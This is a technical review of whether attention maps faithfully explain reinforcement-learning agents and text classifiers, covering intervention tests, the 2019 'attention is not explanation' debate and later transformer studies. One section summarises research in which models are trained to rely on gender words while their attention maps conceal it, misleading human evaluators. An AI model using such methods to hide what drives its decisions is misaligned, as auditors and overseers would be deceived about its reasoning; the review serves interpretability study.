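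In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers use saliency maps to explain reinforcement learning agents, and found that the explanations are often unfalsifiable and can be highly subjective. They recommend using the maps to generate hypotheses. The paper covers saliency maps, but someone who looks at a built-in attention map and comes up with a strategy to fit it is explaining the agent in the same way.

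Pham and Cangelosi, whose own design uses non-overlapping convolutions, were less impressed by the published videos. They found that the bright spots often missed the objects they seemed to belong to. In Space Invaders, one head's attention on the enemies was shifted to the top left and another's to the bottom left. In Atlantis and James Bond, some heads' attention looked random to them. Their companion web page, *pay attention to windows*, lists four more games in which they consider the agent's performance good but its maps almost random: Boxing (743.6 per cent of human level), Crazy Climber (643.9), Ice Hockey (64.1) and Chopper Command (12.3).

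Chopper Command hardly belongs on this list, since an agent that has learned so little could be expected to have a meaningless map. Boxing and Crazy Climber are harder to explain, because the agent plays far better than a human but a viewer still learns nothing from its maps. These maps are implausible, but they could still be faithful if, for example, each bright cell carries information about an object slightly to one side of it. Pham and Cangelosi, who were promoting a rival method, judged the maps by eye, and they acknowledge that no standard benchmark for interpretability exists.

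### A fish pasted into Seaquest

Enemies in Atari games arrive at regular times and places, so an agent could learn a fixed routine, and its attention could follow the enemies without influencing its moves. To test this, Mott and colleagues pasted a picture of an enemy fish into the Seaquest frames that the agent received. The fish came in from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in training. It existed only as pixels, so the game could not register a hit.

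The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired, and turned away. When the fish did not disappear, the agent turned back and fired again. One reviewer called this part of the paper "extremely convincing".

Unlike the videos, this is an intervention, and it is good evidence that the fish's pixels caused the shots, because an agent following a memorised routine would have ignored them. But the paper describes only one sequence and does not report how often the agent reacted this way.

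The experiment also did not isolate the role of attention, because pasting in the fish changed both the input and the attention map. An agent with no attention layer might have fired at the fish too, but the experimenters did not run the test on their baselines. They could have left the fish in the picture and forced the attention weights on it to zero. If the agent had still fired, information about the fish would have been reaching the policy by some other route.

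### Queries that do not depend on memory

When Mott and colleagues replaced the queries from memory with fixed ones, or with weights set by the length of each key, the median over seven games fell from 541.1 per cent to 274.7 and 274.5 respectively. The individual scores are more informative:

| Game | Queries from memory | Fixed queries | Key length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
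| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
| Berzerk | 1,153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1,435.9% | 49.4% |
| Space Invaders | 3,512.8% | 1,798.1% | 2,395.2% |

The median of seven scores is the fourth highest, which for both variants is the Enduro score (the paper's text and table differ by a tenth of a point for fixed queries). Enduro is the only game where all three agents did equally well. The text reports a significant drop in six of the seven games, but the table shows a significant drop in only five. The original agent scored much higher in those five, so the conclusion that memory helps still holds.

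The Seaquest result is harder to interpret. The original agent scored 28.2 per cent in this comparison but 546.5 per cent in the main results, which suggests that one training run in this game is unreliable evidence. The explanation that Seaquest requires little sequential decision-making is based only on this comparison.

A reviewer pointed out that queries from memory, unlike fixed ones, can both reflect the overall state of the task and change over time. The experiment does not separate these two differences. Mott and colleagues replied that the variants can also change their attention over time, because the recurrent layer in the vision core carries information forward. That layer passes information only from each cell to its neighbours, so they think the variants lack information about the task as a whole. This is plausible, but they did not run the direct test the reviewer had proposed,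 a variant with a separate learned mask for each time step.

This experiment tests what makes the agent score well. The two variants also produce attention maps, and a lower score does not make a map less accurate. Mott and colleagues said in their reply that they had lacked the space to compare the agents' strategies.

### Removing the faint weights

For the test in which they cut all weights below a tenth of a map's maximum, the researchers ran the trained agents on each of the four games 15 times with the cut and 15 times without it. As a percentage of the uncut score, the results were:

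- Breakout: 88 ± 11
- Ms. Pac-Man: 89 ± 13
- Seaquest: 116 ± 29
- Space Invaders: 98 ± 12

The figures are consistent with the researchers' conclusion that scores did not get worse, but they are about equally consistent with a loss of 10 or 20 per cent in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man. The test does rule out that these agents got most of their useful information from the dark parts of the map.

The cut is relative to the brightest cell, so it removes nearly every cell from a sharply peaked map and none from a perfectly even one. The test was therefore milder for the heads with widely spread attention.

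The researchers conclude from this result that visual inspection of the maps is a reliable way to see what information the agent uses, which goes a little too far. Removing the dark regions shows that the agent can manage without the values stored there, but a bright region might be just as dispensable. The researchers would have had to remove the bright regions one at a time to find out.

### Comparison with saliency maps

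For their last check, they applied the perturbation method of Greydanus and colleagues to the attention agent and the feedforward baseline in Ms. Pac-Man. They made one saliency map for the action probabilities and another for the estimate of future reward.

In the attention agent, blurring changed the action probabilities mostly at spots around Pac-Man, and these spots matched the bright area of one attention head. Blurring changed the reward estimate at spots further along the corridors, which matched the bright area of another head. In the feedforward baseline, the reward estimate depended mainly on the displayed score.

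This is the only one of the four checks that compares an attention map with the effect of each region on the output. It also has the advantage of linking particular heads to particular outputs. But the researchers judged the match by eye on selected frames and give no measure of overlap. Some agreement is also built into the design, because blurring a cell whose weight is close to zero can hardly change the weighted average unless the blur also changes the weights. Like other perturbation maps, the ones used here leave out whatever the agent remembered from earlier frames.

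The result also complicates the claim about planning, because the head that attended furthest along the corridors mainly affected the reward estimate. In an agent of this type, the reward estimate helps train the policy but doesn't choose moves during play. The long-range scanning in the videos may therefore have more to do with predicting the score than with picking a route.

### How focus changes during training

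These experiments all looked at agents after training. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, followed agents throughout training and tested whether differences in focus predicted differences in behaviour. They call this focus attention, but their agents have no attention layer and their maps are post hoc. They wanted to avoid speculative claims about single frames, and they cite Atrey and colleagues as finding that researchers had verified only 7 per cent of such claims by experiment.

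Their main method is layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the network's output and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share. Beylier and colleagues add up the shares of all the pixels that belong to an object, such as the ball or the bricks, and average over a set $X$ of 50 inputs:

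$$h(o)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{k\in S}R_k(x)\sum_{p\in o}R^{(k)}_p(x).$$

Here $R_k(x)$ is the contribution of neuron $k$ in the last hidden layer to the output, $R^{(k)}_p(x)$ is the contribution of pixel $p$ to that neuron, and $S$ is the set of neurons that account for at least 90 per cent of the total. The inputs stay the same throughout training, so any change in an object's share comes from a change in the network.

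They trained ten agents with each of four learning algorithms on four Atari games. Two of the algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, estimate future rewards and learn from a large store of past experience called a replay buffer. The other two, A2C and PPO, learn a policy from recent play. All the agents had the same convolutional layers.

In Breakout, agents trained with all four algorithms (DQN, QR-DQN, A2C and PPO) at first shifted attention from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and paddle, before their scores had noticeably improved. The bricks' share of attention later climbed back to about 60 per cent in DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed at about 20 per cent in A2C and PPO agents. Performance does not explain this difference, because QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached scores of around 400, while DQN levelled off at about 200.

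If these shares reflect what the agents rely on, changing the bricks should hurt the first two kinds of agent more than the others. Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour and measured the relative change in score,

$$\Delta r=\frac{r_{\text{perturbed}}-r_{\text{unaltered}}}{r_{\text{unaltered}}},$$

which is −1 if the agent loses its whole score. It came close to −1 for DQN and QR-DQN and stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, a similar number of pixels, and this had no measurable effect on any agent.

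This is stronger evidence than the fish example because the maps predicted which agents would fail, and the control shows that an unfamiliar colour alone doesn't disrupt the agents. A similar experiment would work on an agent with built-in attention.

The size of the replay buffer seems to be part of the cause. The bricks' share rose from about 25 to about 60 per cent with larger buffers. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with the new colour. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and there were only three agents for each buffer size.

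In a second study, the group built a version of Pong with two balls. In one variant only the first ball earned rewards, and in another the agent also earned a point each time it hit the second. The group trained 50 agents on each variant, and the agents' profiles differed almost completely between the two ($R=0.97$, where 1 is complete separation). Then 20 agents from each variant played 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls. They mostly went for the ball with the larger share in their profile. Agents trained with the unrewarded second ball sometimes played that ball too, and it had some share in their profiles.

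The third study used a simulated human arm that had to press the button matching a colour on a screen. Agents trained with moving buttons relied more on seeing the buttons than agents trained with fixed buttons ($p=0.009$). With fixed buttons, the agents could apparently rely on their sense of the arm's position. Repeating the analysis with a gradient method showed a difference in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

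The exact shares depend on the method. In custom Pong, the three other saliency methods the researchers tried put more than 60 per cent of the total on the background, and one of them exaggerated the bricks in Breakout for A2C and PPO. Doubling the size of the ball raised its share even in an untrained network, so part of an object's share may reflect its size. The researchers must also list the objects in advance, so the profile cannot easily capture reliance on a relation between objects, such as the distance from the ball to the paddle.

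## Can different attention weights produce the same decision?

Inverting the attention masks of Itaya and colleagues' Atari agents ruined the agents' scores. In 2019, however, researchers found that changing the attention weights of text classifiers often had little effect on the output, even when the new weights highlighted entirely different words. This finding started a dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's decisions at all.

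### The argument from different weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, made two cases against attention maps. One compares attention with other measures of a word's importance. The other is about what happens when somebody changes the weights:

1. If attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should produce a different prediction.
2. In trained models, very different weights often produce nearly the same prediction.
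3. Attention weights therefore do not explain the prediction.

Their main model reads a text with a bidirectional LSTM, which goes through the words in both directions and outputs a hidden state $h_t$ for each of the $T$ words. An attention layer gives each hidden state a weight $\alpha_t$, and the prediction is

$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t h_t\Big),$$

where $\theta$ is a set of learned parameters and $\sigma$ turns the result into probabilities. This is the same kind of weighted average as in the agent of Mott and colleagues, taken over words instead of grid cells. Because the LSTM carries information along the text, the hidden state at one word also reflects the words around it.

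Jain and Wallace trained such models on seven two-way classification tasks, using film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects and hospital discharge summaries. They added question answering and a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. To measure how far a prediction moved, they used the total variation distance (TVD), which for two classes is simply the change in the predicted probability. To measure how far apart two sets of weights are, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

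$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}[\alpha_1\,\|\,\bar\alpha]+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}[\alpha_2\,\|\,\bar\alpha],\qquad \bar\alpha=\tfrac12(\alpha_1+\alpha_2).$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The JSD is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two sets put their weight on entirely different words.

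In the first experiment, they kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text, and recorded the median change in the output. On one negative film review, the model had put a high weight on "waste" and given the review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights moved that score by a median of 0.006. They found many texts where one word had a large weight but giving that weight to a different word made little difference to the output.

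For each text, the second experiment used an optimiser to find weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 in classification or 0.05 in question answering. For the same review, it found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and still gave a score of 0.01. Jain and Wallace found that in most tasks, a large share of texts had alternative weights close to the maximum divergence from the originals. Such weights were only slightly harder to find for texts where the model had concentrated its attention on a few words.

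The results were different when the model decided, rightly or wrongly, that a discharge summary described a diabetic patient. Shuffling the weights then changed the prediction a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these summaries are almost conclusive. They also tried a simple encoder with no LSTM, where each vector depends on only one word. They write that attention behaves better with this encoder on both of their tests, but the figures they give for this cover only its correlation with other importance measures.

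### Why the prediction can stay the same

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain the result with a line of algebra. The weights sum to one, so the classifier can apply its last layer to each hidden state separately and average afterwards:

$$W\sum_i\alpha_i h_i+b=\sum_i\alpha_i\,(Wh_i+b).$$

Each term $Wh_i+b$ is the logit the model would output if all the attention fell on word $i$. Suppose a three-word text has logits of 4.0, 4.2 and 3.9. The weighted average lies between 3.9 and 4.2 for any attention weights, so the probability lies between 0.980 and 0.985. Any attention map would therefore stay within Jain and Wallace's limit of 0.01. If the logits are instead 4, 0 and 0, moving the first word's weight from 0.8 to 0.1 lowers the probability from 0.96 to 0.60.

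In a longer text, some alternative attention weights always produce the same output. A film review in the IMDb set averages 179 words, which allows 178 free choices of weight, and keeping a single output number fixed removes only one of them. But the alternatives can be far from the original weights only if words outside the original highlights have hidden states that lead to the same answer. Tutek and Šnajder found that this was common. On the news task, the average hidden state taken alone gave the model's answer a probability of 0.89. The LSTM had spread the evidence from a few informative words across the whole text, an effect they call lateral information leakage.

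They tried to stop the leak by adding a penalty that keeps each hidden state $h_t$ close to the vector $e_t$ of its own word:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t}\|h_t-e_t\|^2.$$

On IMDb, the penalty lowered the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) from 88.3 to 87.1 out of 100. It also made the weights matter far more, since shuffling them lowered the score by 43.3 points, compared with 13.4 without the penalty. The drop from shuffling also rose from 5.0 to 18.0 points on short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), and from 3.9 to 14.6 on news.

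Without the penalty, the ordinary IMDb model still lost 13.4 points, which means that shuffling reversed a fair number of its decisions. The second premise is therefore true of many texts but not all. In preliminary runs with deeper LSTMs, the loss shrank again, to 3.8 points with two layers and 1.4 with three.

### Two objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, dispute both premises. They first object to how Jain and Wallace obtained their evidence. A model computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and chose new weights separately for each text. They never showed that any single model would produce these alternative weights, and they concede that the attention component might rate the adversarial weights as unlikely.

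This is a good objection to treating the map that highlights "was" as a rival explanation, because no model ever produced that map. The objection is weaker against the shuffling experiment. An intervention usually puts a model in a state it would not have reached by itself, and if shuffling the weights leaves the output unchanged, the output did not depend on their original arrangement.

The other objection is that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that people use attention scores as "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". If a review contains both "dreadful" and "boring", a map that highlights either word points to real evidence, and neither map makes the other false. Jain and Wallace anticipated this objection. They think a model should highlight all the plausible explanations in such a case, but they acknowledge that others may be satisfied with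 a sufficient one.

The reply works less well for the film review, because "was" is not evidence by itself. The hidden state at "was" can support a negative prediction only because it contains information from elsewhere in the text. Both maps may then rely on the same evidence, but a reader who looks at the word highlighted in the second map will not find that evidence there.

### Four tests of a model's attention

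Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed four tests, which they ran on the same LSTM design and six of the two-way tasks.

They first checked whether the models needed attention at all. They trained versions with equal weights on every word and compared F1 scores, this time on a scale from 0 to 1. On the two news tasks, equal weights scored almost the same as learned weights (0.960 against 0.964, and 0.934 against 0.942). If equal weights do just as well, shuffled weights can be expected to do so too, so they dropped these tasks as unsuitable for settling the question. They kept SST as a borderline case.

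Next they measured how much attention varies between models that differ only in their random starting point, or *seed*. They trained eight models per task and compared their maps with those of the original model. On SST the maps were surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes they already varied a lot, so the distant adversarial maps for those patients are less impressive. But this variation also limits how the maps can be used, because if retraining gives much the same predictions with different maps, a map can at most describe one trained model, not the task.

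The third test moves the attention weights into a simpler network. This network processes each word without access to its neighbours, then averages the results using weights that the experimenters supply. If an LSTM's attention picks out informative words, it should also help the simpler network. The table gives F1 scores for this test and, for comparison, for the original LSTM.

| Model and source of weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
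|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word network, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word network, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

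In all four tasks, the simpler network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned by itself. This is good evidence that ordinary training gives more weight to words that are informative on their own, so the weights are not arbitrary.

The adversary in the last row comes from the fourth test, which answers the first objection. Instead of altering weights one text at a time, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole new model $a$ to imitate the predictions of the original model $b$ while making its attention as different as possible:

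$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b).$$

A larger $\lambda$ pushes the attention further from the original. In every task, at least one model's attention differed from the original by an average JSD of more than 0.4 while its F1 score stayed about the same. On IMDb, one model reached a JSD of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 score of 0.905 and predictions that changed by only 0.022 on average. On the diabetes task, the F1 score fell to 0.690 at a similar JSD of 0.646.

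Wiegreffe and Pinter note that such maps are less extreme than those from the text-by-text search, and that they usually make poor guides for the word-by-word network, as the table shows. They take this as evidence that the adversary has lost some of what the original model learned from the data. But the adversarial LSTM on IMDb classified reviews as well as the original did. The simpler network cannot use context, so its poor score shows that the highlighted *words* are uninformative in isolation. The adversary's own hidden states at those words must have been informative, or it could not have classified the reviews. The adversary is therefore a working model that uses the weights on its map, even though readers who rely on the map would look at the wrong words.

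Other researchers have also found limits to this test. Tutek and Šnajder point out that a model trained to copy another's predictions, including its mistakes, is likely to use similar patterns in the data, which narrows the search for different attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different attention when extended to question answering and inference between sentences. Attention may be harder to replace in those tasks, or this training method may just be a poor way to replace it.

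### Training a model to hide what it uses

An adversary that merely avoids another model's attention tends to produce odd maps. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether they could train a model to rely on certain words and produce a map that conceals it. They chose tasks in which some words are known to be needed for high accuracy, marked those words as "impermissible", and added a penalty to the training objective:

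$$\mathcal{R}=-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\alpha_i\Big).$$

The sum is the total attention on the impermissible words $\mathcal I$. The penalty is zero if these words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of the attention approaches 100%. The objective does not penalize the model for using these words in other ways.

In one task, the model had to identify the gender of the person in a biography, which the researchers had labeled from the pronouns alone. In another, it had to tell surgeons from other physicians in data the researchers had skewed so that gender words would help. In the third, each film review came with an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, and every word of the review was impermissible. The researchers tested LSTMs and BERT, a transformer (a network built from many layers of self-attention). The table's BERT results are for a penalty on whichever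 attention head gave the impermissible words the most attention.

| Task and model | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary training: accuracy | Attention on the words | With penalty: accuracy | Attention on the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, LSTM | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | under 0.000001% |
| Gender, BERT | 72.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% | under 0.001% |
| Occupation, LSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.4% | 0.08% |
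| Occupation, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 97.1% | under 0.001% |
| Sentiment, LSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 60.6% | 0.04% |
| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% | 96.2% | 90.7% | under 0.01% |

The gender task gives the clearest evidence. No model without the pronouns scored above 72.8 per cent, so a model that scores 100 per cent must be using them, whatever its attention map shows. The only real failure was on sentiment, where the LSTM's attention moved but its accuracy fell by 16 points. The researchers suspect that the smaller models lacked the capacity to shift their attention and stay accurate at the same time.

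The researchers also found how the models did this. The trained LSTM still classified over 99 per cent of biographies correctly when they set its attention on the pronouns to exactly zero, because its recurrent connections had already copied the information into neighbouring hidden states. A simpler model without those connections fell to about 50 per cent in the same test. It had kept a tiny weight on the pronouns and enlarged their vectors to compensate, much like the dim cell with a large value in the four-cell example. In BERT, the researchers stopped the impermissible words from exchanging information with the other words in every layer, and attention still shifted away from the impermissible words.

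To test whether the maps would fool people, they showed three graduate students 50 occupation predictions with each kind of map. The students thought gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions when they saw the ordinary maps and none when they saw the manipulated ones, although the model was just as accurate and still relied on gender words. Asked how well the maps captured the basis of the predictions, the students gave the manipulated maps 2.67 out of 4, the ordinary maps 3.00, and maps made by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, which tended to put all the attention on one meaningless word, 1.00. Three students are too few for a reliable estimate of how often people would be deceived, but they agreed with each other almost perfectly.

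These experiments avoid the objection about detached weights, since the model itself computes the deceptive weights. They also show that a map can mislead without looking strange or lowering the model's accuracy. The ordinary maps were right, though, because without the penalty the gender models put almost all their attention on the pronouns they depended on. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that any insight from a map depends on knowing the model's training objective, which an outside auditor often does not know. They do not claim that normal training produces deceptive maps.

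### Which premise fails

The first premise is false if an explanation only has to be plausible. People can find two different explanations of one decision convincing, so a second map is not evidence against the first. Wiegreffe and Pinter make this point and add that plausibility should be tested by asking people, which neither they nor Jain and Wallace did.

It is also false if the explanation is only a record of one step in the computation. The weights are the numbers the model multiplied its hidden states by, even if other numbers would have given the same total. But this record only describes hidden states. A reader who takes it to describe words or pixels is assuming that each hidden state mainly represents the input at its position, which is often not true in an LSTM.

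Most people who look at an attention map want a stronger explanation. They want to know which words were responsible for the decision, meaning that the model would have decided differently had it relied on others. For this faithful sense of explanation, the first premise is reasonable, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that Jain and Wallace's requirement is well defined. The remaining dispute is about the second premise, for which the evidence is strong but limited to certain models. The premise holds for many texts when a recurrent encoder has mixed the words together, and the trained adversary on IMDb confirms this without any detached weights. It fails where a few words are decisive, as with the diabetic patients, and Tutek and Šnajder made it fail much more often by keeping each hidden state close to its word.

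Jain and Wallace's conclusion is therefore sound for ordinary recurrent classifiers if it means that a heavily weighted word is not necessarily the reason for the prediction. Their title claims more than that. Wiegreffe and Pinter take a similar position in their summary. They say that the trained weights capture something meaningful about the words, but that the adversarial models are a reason for caution when looking for the one true explanation of a prediction.

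### Current transformers

These experiments mostly used small LSTMs with a single attention layer. Transformers have many more attention maps. Even LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model by current standards, computes 512 for every text, because it has 16 layers with 32 heads each. Nobody seems to have repeated the shuffling experiment or the adversarial search on current large transformers in 2025 or 2026, although reviews such as *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) still rely on the 2019 results when they warn against reading raw attention as a cause. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau say in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) that neither side of the original debate gave its claims a firm theoretical basis.

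Dangal and Shakya (2026) report the closest recent intervention in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They added a constant to the attention logits of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every layer of four language models, the largest with 3.2 billion parameters. This raised attention on those tokens by 16 to 24 per cent in the models for which they report it. The change had no effect on the behaviour of GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, seemed to do some harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B, and had mixed effects in OPT-1.3B that roughly cancelled out. They conclude that these tokens contribute through what their hidden states contain, not through the attention they get.

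The result agrees with the LSTM experiments but is much weaker evidence. The change in attention was small compared with moving nearly all of it to different words. Dangal and Shakya ran the two LLaMA models with only two seeds each. They also confirmed the shift in attention only for words five positions apart, while the null results are for words 40 to 90 positions apart.

Several groups have run experiments similar to the test with equal weights. *Why Attention Fails* (2025) reports that transformers for forecasting time series performed about as well on most datasets when the researchers replaced the attention weights with an average, a fixed pattern or zeros. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) finds that many language tasks do not need attention that adapts to the input. The exception is retrieval, where the model has to find an earlier passage and copy what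 followed it. If Wiegreffe and Pinter's reasoning carries over, attention is most worth testing as an explanation on retrieval tasks, since a map can hardly explain a decision that the model could have made as well with a fixed pattern. But these experiments mainly show what a model can learn without adaptive attention, not that a model trained with it ignores its weights.

More recently, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compared GPT-style language models that differ only in their training run, and found that heads in the middle layers vary the most, and more so in deeper models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads that attend to the previous word emerged at a similar point in training across seeds, between about 500 and 2,000 steps, but in different places in the network. An explanation that names a particular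 head may therefore not apply to a retrained copy of the same model.

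## Do the inputs with the most attention matter most?

The brighter parts of an attention map may not have mattered more to the decision, although people usually read the map as a ranking of importance. This reading can be wrong even when no other weights would have given the same output. Researchers have tested it by comparing attention with other measures of importance and by removing inputs to see whether the decision changes.

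### Correlation with gradients and deletions

Jain and Wallace's other argument against attention maps used two such measures. A word's gradient is how fast the prediction changes as the word's input changes, with the attention weights held fixed. Its leave-one-out score is the change in the prediction when the experimenter deletes the word and reruns the model. For each text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention and by each measure. They then compared the attention ranking with each of the other two using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

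For the LSTM models, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the class. With leave-one-out scores, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. On IMDb film reviews, the τ with gradients was 0.37, which means that attention and gradients ranked about 69 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The averages were much higher, between 0.48 and 0.84, for the simple encoder that processes each word separately.

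The correlation of 0.08 comes from the task of distinguishing posts about hockey from posts about baseball. Wiegreffe and Pinter set this task aside, along with others, because equal attention weights did almost as well as learned ones, so the low correlation is not very informative.

A long text also contains many words that hardly matter, and their more or less random order lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but argue that the same noise should lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Those two measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 or more on average, except on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Jain and Wallace leave open the possibility that attention identifies the few most important words and only gets the rest in the wrong order.

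### When the yardsticks disagree

Low agreement with another measure is evidence against attention only if the other measure is right. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared five of the newer measures to see how well they agree with each other. The five included LIME, which deletes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the results, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The paper tested them on an LSTM with attention and on DistilBERT, a small transformer, using 500 texts from each of five text tasks.

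| Average Kendall's τ | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Among the five measures | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Between the measures and attention | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The LSTM results repeat the pattern that Jain and Wallace found, but with DistilBERT the measures agreed slightly better with attention than with one another. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, another method, had a τ of 0.87 on short film reviews with the LSTM and only 0.05 with DistilBERT.

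Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using agreement between rankings to grade explanations. They argue that a ranking describes only a small part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. For example, if two words together create a contradiction between sentences, there may be no fact about which of them matters more. By this argument, a low τ for transformers is much weaker evidence that attention fails to explain their outputs. The argument also undermines a common defence of modified attention mechanisms, whose designers cite a higher correlation with gradients as evidence that the new weights are more faithful.

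Their accuracy figures suggest another reason for caution, because how much a model benefited from attention didn't predict how well its attention agreed with the other measures. Replacing the LSTM's attention with equal weights changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point on all five tasks. The same change lowered DistilBERT's accuracy by up to 18 points, yet its attention agreed with the other measures no better than the LSTM's did.

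### Removing the most attended input

A more direct test is to remove an input and see whether the decision changes. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) did this at the attention layer by setting one or more weights to zero, scaling up the rest to sum to one, and rerunning only the final classification layer. This test is easier to pass than Jain and Wallace's comparison because it ignores how the words were processed before the attention layer, and the weights only have to correctly rank the vectors being averaged by importance.

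Their main model first uses attention to combine the words of each sentence into one vector, then uses it again to combine the sentences. They removed either the most attended sentence or another chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of texts with each outcome.

| Dataset | Only the top sentence changes the decision | Only the random sentence does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
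| Yahoo Answers (topics) | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDb (ratings) | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon (ratings) | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp (ratings) | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

The top sentence is a better guess than a random one, by almost nine to one on IMDb and almost three to one on Amazon. But for most texts, removing it did not change the model's decision. Repetition probably explains part of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it. Serrano and Smith still found the result surprising, because these models usually choose among ten sentences or fewer. Even when the top sentence had 0.4 more weight than the random one, removing either one often moved the output probabilities by almost the same amount.

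To deal with repetition, they then removed items one after another until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared four orders: random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each weight, and by that gradient multiplied by the weight. The attention order usually needed fewer removals than the random order, but often many more than the gradient order. In each of the 16 models whose encoder mixed neighbouring words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it needed more.

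This test somewhat favours the gradient. Changing the decision requires removing evidence *for* the chosen class, which the gradient singles out, while attention may also fall on evidence against that class. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that this definition of importance is narrow and list it as a limitation. But most viewers interpret a highlighted word as a reason for the decision, so the definition matches how people use the maps.

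The number of removals also makes it hard to give a short explanation. In models with a recurrent encoder and attention over hundreds of words, the decision often stayed the same until the researchers had removed most of the words, whichever order they used. In many cases, it changed only after they had removed a long list of words with tiny weights.

### Small weights on large values

In the earlier four-cell example, the second cell contributed more to the output than the first despite its lower weight, because its value was ten times as large. The same arithmetic explains why removing a heavily weighted item can have no effect. Let $c_i$ be the logit that the final layer would output for item $i$ alone, and let $\bar c=\sum_i\alpha_i c_i$ be the logit it actually outputs. Removing item $i$ and rescaling the other weights changes the logit by

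$$\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(\bar c-c_i).$$

Removing an item changes the output by an amount that depends on its attention weight and on how far the item differs from the average. If every sentence of a review is equally negative, $c_i$ equals $\bar c$ for all of them, and removing the sentence with the most attention does not change the output.

The formula also shows how reasonable measures of importance can disagree. In the four-cell example, removing the first cell raises the output from 1.91 to about 5.8, while removing the second lowers it to about 0.9. The first cell has the larger effect when removed, but the second contributes the larger share of the output. Removing the first cell raises the output even though its share is positive, because its attention weight passes mostly to the second cell. Both answers are right, since the shares describe the sum the network computed and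 removal produces a different sum.

### Vectors that mix in their neighbours

Serrano and Smith's tests apply to the vectors that enter the attention layer, but a viewer wants to know about words or pixels. Each vector may contain information from many of them. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing caused the low correlations they found, and Tutek and Šnajder later demonstrated the mixing in recurrent encoders.

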